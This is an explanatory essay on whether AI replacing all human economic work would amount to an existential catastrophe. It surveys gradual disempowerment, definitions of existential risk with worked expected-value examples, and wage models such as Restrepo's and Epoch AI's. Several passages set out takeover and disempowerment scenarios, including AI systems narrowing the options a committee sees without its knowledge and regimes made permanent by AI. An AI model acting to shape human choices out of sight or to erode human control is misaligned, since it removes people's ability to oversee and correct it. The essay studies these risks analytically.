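# Loss of economic contribution, human agency and existential risk

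## The claim and the losses it combines

Machines have long taken over particular kinds of human work, and people have moved into other kinds. Artificial intelligence (AI) could leave them no other kinds to move into. If AI systems and robots could do every useful job better than people and for less money, human labour would have almost no market value. Some researchers think that humanity would then also lose its influence over governments, markets and culture, and they count that outcome as an existential catastrophe. Writers disagree about the exact definition of this term, but it covers any event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Others worry more about purpose than influence, and ask what people would live for if nobody had a use for their efforts.

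The best-known version of the claim comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have on the whole served people, largely because these systems could not run without them. If machines replaced people, the systems could drift away from human wishes until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme case, people might no longer be able to feed themselves.

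*The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture by a speaker who works at OpenAI, published by Hyperdimensional, describes the same process inside a single company. AI systems do the firm's research, negotiate its contracts, allocate its capital and run its factories, all better than rival firms whose human staff use AI as a tool. Managers who insist on approving decisions only slow the business down, so they give up control. If that happens across the world economy, people may live comfortably but have no say in its direction. This can happen without any machine rebelling or any owner wanting it, even when each decision to delegate is sensible.

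So far this is a prediction. In its strongest form, the claim adds the value judgment that such a future would be as bad as extinction, or nearly so. Researchers have worked much more on the prediction than on the judgment. Kulveit and colleagues spend most of their paper on how people might lose influence. They say little about why this would be so bad even if everyone stayed comfortable, beyond remarking that humanity could no longer direct economic resources toward its chosen ends. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) put permanent disempowerment in the same family of outcomes as extinction, but they admit that this classification rests partly on normative judgments about which forms of influence matter. Belonging to the same family also doesn't make two outcomes equally bad. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, acknowledges in its problem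 profile *Gradual disempowerment* that a reader might accept the whole prediction and still think the resulting future good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

### A short history

The worry about purpose is the older one. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth might solve the problem of subsistence within a hundred years, and he dreaded the readjustment that would follow when mankind lost "its traditional purpose". The hundred years are nearly over and most adults still work for a living, so Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the forecast very wrong.

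Ziesche and Yampolskiy later coined the term "i-risk" for the loss of purpose in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*. It refers to futures in which people cannot pursue their *ikigai*, a Japanese word for a reason to live. Their paper *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe* treats i-risk as a separate level of risk alongside extinction and mass suffering.

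The worry about control came from a different literature, on AI catastrophe, which usually described a takeover in which AI systems seized decisive power against human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues published their slower alternative in January 2025. By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticizes such accounts, was treating gradual scenarios as a separate class with several groups of authors. That October, the idea reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which grouped lost jobs, lost skills and lost political leverage under one heading.

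### Contribution, agency and purpose

A person's economic contribution is what their work adds to output that others are willing to pay for. Agency is the ability to form aims and bring about results through one's own decisions and actions. Purpose means having aims that seem worth pursuing and that one's own effort helps to achieve. The three often occur together, since a job can provide an income, social standing and a reason to get up in the morning, but a person can easily have one without the others.

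A retired bus driver can keep her agency and purpose after her economic contribution has permanently ended. She no longer sells her labour, but she votes, complains about the bus timetable at council meetings, decides where to live and whom to see, sings in a choir and is learning Italian.

Suppose a man sews shirts for export twelve hours a day under a dictatorship. He contributes a lot to the economy, and the regime lives off the work of people like him, but he has no vote and can't change jobs without permission. Contribution therefore does not guarantee agency. He may still have a strong sense of purpose, because he is putting two daughters through school. His contribution may also give him a little protection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that the threat of an uprising restrains the worst abuses. Similarly,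 the state has some reason to keep the shirt-maker alive and working because it benefits from his labor, even though he has no say in how it treats him.

Keynes gave another example, the rich who have an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties". He thought that most of them had failed disastrously at the problem of how to live. An heir of this sort has plenty of agency. He can go anywhere, fund a political party, and take up or drop any project, but he can't think of one worth taking up. Because he does no work, his case doesn't show that purpose can vanish while contribution remains. A well-paid consultant who is convinced that nobody reads her reports does show this. Her clients pay for them gladly and she is free to resign, but she doesn't see the point of the work.

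Such cases are limited evidence because each involves one person in a society where most others still work. Other people's current output pays for the retired driver's pension, and she votes in a state that still depends on taxpayers. Her example shows that losing one's economic contribution is different from losing one's agency, but not that agency would survive if everyone retired permanently and at the same time. The gradual disempowerment argument is about that second case.

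### One person's agency and humanity's

"Agency" covers both individual agency, a person's control over their own life, and collective agency, humanity's ability to steer its institutions and change course when it wants to. One can grow while the other shrinks. When a democracy at war conscripts its young men, the voters are steering the state, but each conscript has very little control over his own days. Conversely, one can imagine a country where people freely choose their friends, homes and hobbies but cannot, even together, change what the army does or how the economy uses its energy.

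*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal measure for the individual kind, for someone who takes advice from an AI system. The measure holds fixed the goals the person had at the start, and then compares two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

The first is how well the person could have done by those goals with no adviser. The second is how well, on average, their actual course at time *t* will serve the same goals. A positive result means that the person is worse placed than if they had never asked for advice, which can happen even if they respond to each message in the way that best serves them. The paper's model covers a person whose goals stay the same while their power to reach them shrinks. It does not cover a person whose goals change under the adviser's influence, which is a sizeable omission if agency includes forming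 one's own aims. The index also does not measure whether a society can change course.

No comparable formula exists for the collective kind. Sienicki and Sienicki place human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, without units or a threshold. Their verbal description is more useful. It makes agency depend on whether people can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. People need not supervise every action or understand every machine. By that standard, delegation alone is not a loss of agency. For example, a board that uses an AI system to run a factory keeps its agency if it can remove the system.

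But the ability to revise may fade without anyone noticing. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, gives an example in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview in Homeland Security News Wire. An AI system with no vote on a committee draws up the options the committee chooses from. The members vote freely but never see what the system left out. Boudreaux expects this would feel like convenience, or even relief. He also describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue every other value they have, which may explain why some writers rank its loss above most other losses.

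Humanity has only partial collective agency now, and a fair comparison has to start from there. One may object that it has none to lose, because no "we" decides where the world is going, and some two hundred governments and a great many firms mostly react to one another. Hyperdimensional's lecturer concedes that no one is in control from the top, but replies that human beings together are still the prime actor on Earth, with no other species seriously competing for resources. That is true, but a species can be unrivalled without being able to direct where the world goes, and humanity's record of doing so, on arms races or carbon emissions for example, is patchy.

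### Two meanings of "existential"

The term "existential risk" is also ambiguous. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes its colloquial sense, human extinction, from the canonical sense that specialists use, which also includes the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. Both senses concern humanity's existence and future.

The other meaning comes from existentialist philosophy and concerns what makes a life worth living. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, uses the word this way on purpose. It dismisses the apocalyptic scenarios as science fiction and warns instead that people may hand over so many daily judgments, such as whom to hire or what to watch, that they lose the ability to judge. In the essay's view, the species would survive this, but "our way of existing will be impoverished". A review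 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective calls the vocabulary shared by existentialism and the study of existential risk a coincidence, which seems right. Neither meaning implies the other, since people facing extinction may still lead meaningful lives, and a species with a secure future may not.

Writing about unneeded workers often shifts between the two meanings of "existential". When CBS News reports that the decay of human skills and critical thinking "poses an existential danger to humanity", the phrase could mean that people will lead emptier lives, or that they will become unable to correct machines they depend on. The first reading needs evidence about how people fare without demanding work. Showing that it is true would not establish the second, which needs evidence about institutions over a very long time.

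### Five worlds

Some fixed cases help to separate the losses. In World A nobody needs anyone's work, but people live well, have purpose and govern themselves. Each of the other worlds lacks something that people in World A have.

| World | Economic contribution | Purpose | Collective agency | Material life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | yes | yes | good |
| B | none | no | yes | good |
| C | none | yes | no | good |
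| D | none | yes | no | basic needs go unmet |
| E | humanity is extinct | – | – | – |

In World A, everybody lives as the retired driver does. Only useful human work is missing, so anyone who holds that its end is in itself a catastrophe must also hold that World A is one. In World B, what Keynes feared has happened, but the population still governs itself and could in principle decide to do something about it.

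In World C, the hard case, people are comfortable, busy with things they care about, and in charge of their private lives, but they cannot change the direction of their civilisation. This corresponds roughly to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth and lose their influence. World D is what they call absolute disempowerment, a worse version in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. World D's inhabitants are listed in the table as having purpose only so that C and D differ in just one respect. In practice, hunger would probably weaken both their purpose and their individual agency.

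World C also covers a wide range of outcomes. 80,000 Hours mentions versions of disempowerment that could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems expertly managing a society of happy people. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all part in economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. People lack collective agency in both cases, but the second would clearly be worse to live in.

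The five worlds don't cover every possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki also list irreversible civilisational collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild, and this matches none of the five because machines keep production going in A to D. The descriptions also don't specify how each world came about. World C might follow from decades of sensible delegation or from a sudden takeover. Each description covers a single moment, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that describing a state cannot establish that it is irreversible. If World C lasted ten years and ended through a successful reform movement, it would be an unpleasant episode in human history. The claim that World C belongs in the same category as World E depends on World C lasting more or less for ever.

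## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Permanence alone would not put World C in the same category as human extinction, because a permanent change can be small. The loss of the dodo is probably permanent, for example, but it has barely changed humanity's prospects. A definition of existential catastrophe has to specify both how large the loss must be and how long it must last, and researchers have disagreed about both since 2002.

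The simplest option is to count only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) start there in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, defining an existential catastrophe as any event that ends the existence of our descendants. Of Worlds A to E, only World E then qualifies, no matter how severe the hunger in World D. They like the definition's precision but reject it because of a case in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage happened thousands of years earlier, when the regime took over and extinction became a matter of time.

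Even the extinction definition needs revising. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should cover only premature extinction. She also thinks it should not focus only on *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved into a different species, or if beings we created replaced us, nothing of great value need be lost as long as the successors were also intelligent and sentient. It does not matter which planet they live on either. She therefore reads "humanity" as short for "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life", which excludes unrelated aliens. In this broad sense, World E would not be a catastrophe if machines with good lives of their own had replaced us.

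### Lost potential

The wider concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A group can recover from an endurable harm or learn to cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them permanently, leaving them far less chance of the kind of life they want. His examples for one person are death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humanity as a whole.

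Bostrom's idea of a terminal harm requires irreversibility but not physical misery. A prisoner serving a life sentence, for example, may be warm and well fed for forty years. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as terminal for many of its victims but endurable for humanity, because the species could eventually recover.

He also allowed for slow catastrophes from the start. His 2002 paper divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, by which he means having far greater capacities than ours. One of his crunches is a stable world order that stops technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content. In a shriek, a posthuman world arises but contains only a narrow range of what would have been possible and desirable,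 perhaps because one small group imposed its own values. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have disappeared or nearly so, which can happen without anyone seizing power or intending the result.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom changed the second half of his definition to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the four classes with new ones, which Cremer and Kemp (2024), who object to the whole approach, describe in *Democratising Risk*. All four refer to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. In extinction, humankind dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good,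 keeps collapsing, or levels off. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then ruins them before realising its full potential.

A world in which machines do all useful work might well be technologically mature. If people were still alive in it, it would probably have to be a flawed realisation to count as a catastrophe under this scheme, and most of the argument would then be about whether it was "irredeemably" flawed.

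The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the possibilities by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

According to a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them. Some people want an enforced dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An undesired dystopia comes about even though nobody wants it. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of a race for the lowest costs that leaves most people in bleak conditions on extremely low wages. Most people want a desired dystopia because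 they don't know what they are giving up. Shortform's example is a society that lets disease spread unchecked because it believes treatment is immoral.

Undesired dystopias resemble gradual disempowerment, since in both cases competition produces a result that nobody chose. Counting desired dystopias as existential catastrophes implies that a population's satisfaction with its world does not prove that the world is acceptable, so the standard of value has to come from something other than popular approval. It is less clear how bad a dystopia has to be to count. Ord's phrase is "little or no value", whereas the phrase on the EA Forum page is "devoid of most value". A world that kept 40 per cent of its potential value would fit the second description but not the first.

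### Expected value

The word "potential" makes Bostrom's definition hard to apply when there is some chance of recovery. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping, and ask whether its arrival is an existential catastrophe under that definition. It seems wrong to say no, because everyone has the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. It is also odd to say yes, because humanity might escape, and then the loss would not have been permanent.

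They solve this by counting any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value" as an existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". If humanity later escapes from the regime, they still count the takeover as a catastrophe, and say that a second event, an existential eucatastrophe, raised expected value again. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Their example of an existential eucatastrophe is the origin of life.

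Greaves turns this idea into a precise test. An event *C* qualifies if

$$\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[V\mid C] \;>\; \alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[V\mid X]\bigr)$$

Here *V* is the value of how things turn out, and 𝔼[*V*] is its expected value before the event. The left-hand side is the drop in expected value if *C* happens. *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The difference in the brackets is the expected value lost if *X* happens, which Greaves uses to measure the value of humanity's future. If α is 90 per cent, *C* must be at least nine tenths as bad as *X* to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests this figure but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is equally vague.

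The test also covers events worse than extinction. If a regime kept billions of people in torment for ever, the loss could exceed 100 per cent of the future's value.

But the benchmark only works if premature extinction would be very bad, which some people deny. Greaves mentions views on which preventing suffering matters much more than adding happiness, and the view that humans harm other animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement. Suppose someone holds one of these views and rates the expected future at 10 points below extinction. The bracket is then −10, and with α at 50 per cent the threshold is −5. Every event that makes things worse would count as an existential catastrophe, and so would one that improved them by 4 points. Greaves accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark. They might still find the concept useful, because they could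 agree that a permanent totalitarian state would be terrible.

### A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

Greaves has her own version of the regime that might fall. A global dictatorship uses advanced technology to secure its rule and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of about 1 per cent that people overthrow it. She doesn't put a value on life under this regime, so the figures here are only an illustration. Set extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future before the takeover at 100. Suppose that the dictatorship is worth 5 if it lasts, and that a successful revolt would restore the old prospects in full. Expected value after the takeover is then

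$$0.01\times 100 + 0.99\times 5 = 5.95$$

The takeover has destroyed 94.05 of the original 100 points, so it qualifies whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. Better odds of escape change the result:

| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Loss | Qualifies at α = 50% | Qualifies at α = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 95 | yes | yes |
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05 | yes | yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5 | yes | no |
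| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5 | no | no |

With these values, the stricter threshold excludes any regime that people have more than about a 5 per cent chance of overthrowing, while the looser one excludes a regime only if that chance is above about 47 per cent. Greaves finds both thresholds reasonable, so two people could agree on every fact about a dictatorship and still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

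Ord also considers a reading on which "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible. Before the takeover, that future might have been worth 1,000, far above the average of 100. Humanity could still reach it afterwards by way of the 1 per cent chance, so on this reading the dictatorship has destroyed no potential. Greaves takes this as a reason to drop the reading. She also argues that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put an extinct humanity back together atom by atom, so even extinction would leave the best possible future unchanged. Counting only realistic possibilities would make the definition depend on probability, since that is what makes a possibility realistic, and once probabilities matter, she argues, the natural measure is expected value.

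Greaves also considers a reading on which humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This has some appeal, because we often speak of a person's potential in roughly that way. However, many of the disasters that worry people are disasters because nobody expects humanity to act so well. Someone would be relying on this reading if they argued that the people of World C had kept their potential because they could take back control if they all acted wisely together. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, means the same as "expected value", and that the second term is less confusing.

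Cotton-Barratt and Ord also conclude from the expected-value definition that humanity would suffer two existential catastrophes if it entered the regime and later lost its last hope of escape. This is correct only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. With the numbers above, losing that hope lowers expected value by about 16 per cent, from 5.95 to 5, which is below both thresholds.

The same arithmetic makes slow declines hard to classify. A decline might take 22 steps, each removing a tenth of the remaining expected value. No single step would remove close to 50 per cent, but less than 10 of the original 100 points would remain at the end. The whole decline would pass Greaves's test at either α, but only if decades of small changes can count as one event. She doesn't limit how long an event may last. She thinks it natural, though not obligatory, to exclude pure non-events, such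 as never settling other planets, but decades of delegation to machines would not be a pure non-event.

### Causing a catastrophe and learning of one

The formula above uses conditioning, which means working out what one should expect after learning that *C* has happened. Greaves prefers a different operation, because conditioning can count learning of a disaster as the disaster itself. In her example, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else lives in misery and hopes for a successful revolt, until they learn that the dictatorship is permanent.

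Suppose, on the same scale as before, that the public had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the regime was permanent and a 90 per cent chance of regaining the old prospects. The expected value of their future was then 90.5. Conditioning on the discovery that the regime is permanent lowers it to 5, a loss of about 94 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed a loss that the takeover had caused years earlier.

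Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging. Roughly, this means working out what would follow if the discovery took place, while keeping fixed everything it would not cause. Finding out about the regime doesn't make it permanent, so the probability that it is permanent stays at 10 per cent, the expected value stays at 90.5, and the discovery doesn't count as a catastrophe. The method oddly gives weight to worlds in which the new evidence is misleading, but it does separate what an event causes from what it reveals. Greaves admits that the example isn't decisive. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to waste money on preventing it, since nobody can make bad news less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

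Definitions of existential risk also differ in the kind of probability they use. Bostrom uses subjective probabilities, so he counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although this was physically impossible, people at the time couldn't be sure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those the available evidence supports, whether or not anyone has worked them out.

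Greaves's choice creates a problem with past catastrophes. If a dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known since then that it is permanent, an evaluator in 2023 already expects a bleak future, so the takeover makes no further difference to the calculation. Her answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence available before it happened. She notes a similar difficulty with losses that people see coming. When a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival barely lowers expected value and so doesn't count as a catastrophe. Whether a slow loss of influence that observers had predicted for decades counted as one would depend heavily on the date from which it was measured.

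One could avoid probabilities by counting only the value that an event actually destroys. Shortly after a takeover, nobody could then be sure whether it had been an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. Harmless acts could also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and when, and therefore which people are born, and one of those people might set up a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think the implication is worse than strange.

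### Permanence and kinds of value

The formula contains no condition about time, and Greaves uses an unrealistic case to show why one might be needed. A sadist creates an enormous number of people in this century, more than would otherwise live in all the centuries after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. The suffering could outweigh the value of the entire future, so the case satisfies the formula. However, the disasters that people actually worry about reduce the value of the future for as long as it lasts. Her preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

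This seems to bring back the problem of the regime that might fall, since a loss that people have a 1 per cent chance of reversing is not certain to be permanent. The two conditions are compatible if one also judges permanence in advance. On the day of the takeover, the expected value of the period after the year 3000, or any later date, is already very low. In the sadist's case, the outlook from 2200 onwards is as good as it was before, so the loss is not permanent.

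The remaining issue is what kinds of value count. Greaves's examples of catastrophes without extinction are a collapse that leaves a small population at subsistence level, a totalitarian state in which most people live badly, and climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support. Each involves far less welfare than there would otherwise be, but she says in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could in principle count as well. If the inhabitants of World C live as well as they would have with control of their civilisation, and there are as many of them, no welfare has been lost. World C could then be an existential catastrophe only if self-government has great value apart from its effect on people's welfare. Greaves's definition is compatible with that view but gives no reason to hold it.

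### The objection from contested values

Cremer and Kemp argue that all these definitions tacitly rest on a particular moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. They trace it to three ideas: that we ought to maximise total well-being, that posthuman lives could be much better than ours, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists want to maximise total well-being.

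Their best example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war, although many people would call such a future a triumph.

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's more neutral wording doesn't help. Ord wants humanity to reduce the risks to its potential first, and then to work out what that potential is during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't protect something before they know what it is. They argue that an abstract definition hides the values of whoever applies it, whereas Bostrom's values are at least visible. They also complain that nobody has specified how large a loss must be, or how likely to be permanent, to count as an existential catastrophe. They recommend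 studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which societies are worth having.

The billion-year example is a strong objection to the 2013 classes, because they measure success by technological maturity, which is a contestable goal. It is a weaker objection to the definitions based on expected value. Those leave "value" open, so a reader can include equality and sustainability, and the billion-year future may then rank near the top. Cremer and Kemp also say the approach equates that future with nuclear extinction, but two events can pass the same test without being equally bad, as losses of 51 and 100 points do when α is 50 per cent.

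Cremer and Kemp's proposed separation cannot remove values from the subject. An extinction-only definition avoids most of the dispute, but it excludes a regime that rules for thousands of years. Anyone who wants to include such a regime has to say what is bad about it. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this, since they suggest specifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Bostrom accepted it in 2002, when he wrote that nobody can tell which outcomes are "shrieks" without knowing what is desirable.

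Some critics would rather widen the category. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide belongs in it because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. Bostrom had classed genocide as terminal for its victims but local in scope. This dispute also depends on values, particularly on how much humanity as a whole loses when a people and its way of life disappear.

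Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that the definitions cannot be applied without contested judgments, but this is a reason to state those judgments openly rather than abandon the category. Anyone who proposes a scenario as an existential catastrophe has to say how much of the future's value it would destroy, and compared with what. World C might be worth 5 or 95 on the scale used above, and the definitions give no reason to prefer either number. They also have to say how long the loss would last and how likely recovery is, since even a 10 per cent chance of escape can change whether the scenario qualifies. Finally, they have to say whose standard they are using, especially where the people living in the scenario would say they are perfectly happy.

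## What it would mean for human work to stop mattering economically

Worlds A to D all assume that nobody's work is needed, which goes further than most predictions about AI and jobs. Someone who expects machines to "take over work" may mean that there will be fewer jobs, that wages will fall, that the labour share (the proportion of total income paid to workers) will shrink, or that output would hardly change if everybody stopped working. Only the last of these is a full loss of economic contribution, and any of the others can happen without it.

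In the United States, the measures moved in different directions in late 2026. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment was down to 4.0 per cent from 4.5 per cent a year earlier because the workforce had shrunk. In the third quarter, the labour share fell to 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also reports that hourly compensation rose 1.0 per cent over the year after inflation.

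The labour share can fall almost to zero while employment and pay stay the same. In a hypothetical economy, workers receive 60 of the 100 produced each year. Machines then raise output to 10,000, while total pay stays at 60 after inflation, so the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the same people hold the same jobs at the same pay, nobody is poorer, and anyone who owns part of a machine is richer.

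We can't tell from the labour share alone whether these workers still matter. If machines could do each of their jobs for what the workers now earn, a general strike would reduce output by about 60, to 9,940. But if only people could restart the power stations after a fault, a strike might stop nearly all production, even though workers receive only 0.6 per cent of income. Essential work can pay badly when many people can do it, because an employer can easily replace any one worker.

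Even in the first version, people still add 60 to output, as much as they used to earn. A barber's customers, for example, value their haircuts as much as before. "Full loss of contribution" therefore means a loss relative to the size of the economy, and the "none" in the descriptions of Worlds A to D is a simplification.

### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting jobs to survive is comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. A person can have this advantage even over a machine that is better at everything.

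Suppose a robot can draft 100 contracts or cook 100 meals in an hour, while Maria can draft one contract or cook ten meals. The robot gives up one contract for each meal it cooks, and Maria gives up only a tenth of a contract, so her comparative advantage is in cooking. If she drafts while the robot splits its hour equally between the two tasks, they produce 51 contracts and 50 meals. If she cooks ten meals instead, the robot has to cook only 40, which leaves it 36 minutes for contracts. Together they produce 60 contracts and the same 50 meals. The robot's owner therefore has a reason to hire her even though the robot cooks ten times as fast.

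The argument depends on robot time being scarce. If the owner could run another robot for nothing, Maria's help would save nothing. How scarce robot time is also limits her pay. An hour of her cooking saves six minutes of robot time, so nobody will pay her more for that hour than six minutes of robot time costs. If robots rent for $200 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, she can earn at most $2, which may not buy her lunch, even though her comparative advantage has not changed. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that people gain from specialising and trading, but the gain may be too small to live on.

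Comparative advantage doesn't give Maria much bargaining power either. If she refuses to work, the owner loses six minutes of robot time. If every cook in the country went on strike, the owners would lose at most the cost of enough robots to replace them. Coal miners can threaten far more in a country that heats its homes with coal and has no other miners, and this has mattered in politics as well as in pay negotiations.

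A post on the EA Forum, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, compares people with horses. We still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than we did before cars. The post concludes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to a whole economy. He starts from two premises. People eventually develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with computers, including physical work through machines that the computers control. And computing power, or compute, is finite at any moment but grows without limit. The amount of a given kind of work *ω* done at time *t* is

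$$X_t(\omega)=L_t(\omega)+\frac{Q_t(\omega)}{\alpha_t(\omega)}$$

*L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute spent on the same work, and *α* is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. If *α* is 50, then 100 units of compute do two units of human work. If *α* is infinite, machines can't do the work at all. By the first premise, *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work.

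Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or that work becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests food, energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price soaring. For this category he suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

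His main result is that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. If only people did a certain kind, its roughly fixed supply would hold back the rest of the economy as it grew, until it became worth using compute to do that work too. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve such work for humans, because when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods. For example, one human cook can't feed a whole city, so robots will have to cook as well.

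In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y_t = A\Bigl(Q_t+\sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\Bigr)$$

*H(s)* is the amount of human skill *s*, CEU(*s*) is the compute that would replace one unit of it in the most compute-intensive task it is good for, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute produces. The plus sign matters because it means that, in Restrepo's long run, human work adds to what machines would produce without it. Before AGI, human work and machines multiply each other's effects, so a factory without workers may produce nothing, however good its machines are.

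A worker therefore earns *A* × CEU(*s*), the value of the compute that her work saves, which in Maria's case is six minutes of robot time. People who do supplementary work that machines haven't taken over earn less than this, since otherwise someone would automate their jobs. Total pay therefore has a ceiling, while compute and output grow without limit, so the labour share tends towards zero.

Restrepo's more encouraging result is that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they would be without any AI. He argues that a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what people produced before it existed. In a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently, moving them there cannot raise output, so they must be producing, and earning, at least as much where they are. The result applies only to total wages, so some workers could earn much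 less than before while others earn more.

What limits automation also affects how suddenly wages change. If a shortage of compute slows automation, wages change gradually and people have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a task all at once, and workers with no other task to move to suffer a sudden pay cut.

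If human work stopped mattering economically, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed". He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the long run he describes, the loss would barely affect it.

### Whether wages would hold up

The no-AGI zone works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Maria could cook for herself instead of selling her labour cheaply, but she would still need a kitchen and ingredients.

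Epoch AI builds its pessimism on this point. Suppose, with illustrative weights, that output is

$$Y=A\,L^{0.4}K^{0.4}W^{0.2}$$

where *L* is all labour, human and artificial, *K* is physical capital such as factories, *W* is land, and *A* is now the level of technology. Land stays fixed. Each time labour and capital both double, output rises by only 74 per cent, and the wage falls by 13 per cent. After ten doublings, wages are a quarter of what they were, unless technology has become four times as productive in the meantime.

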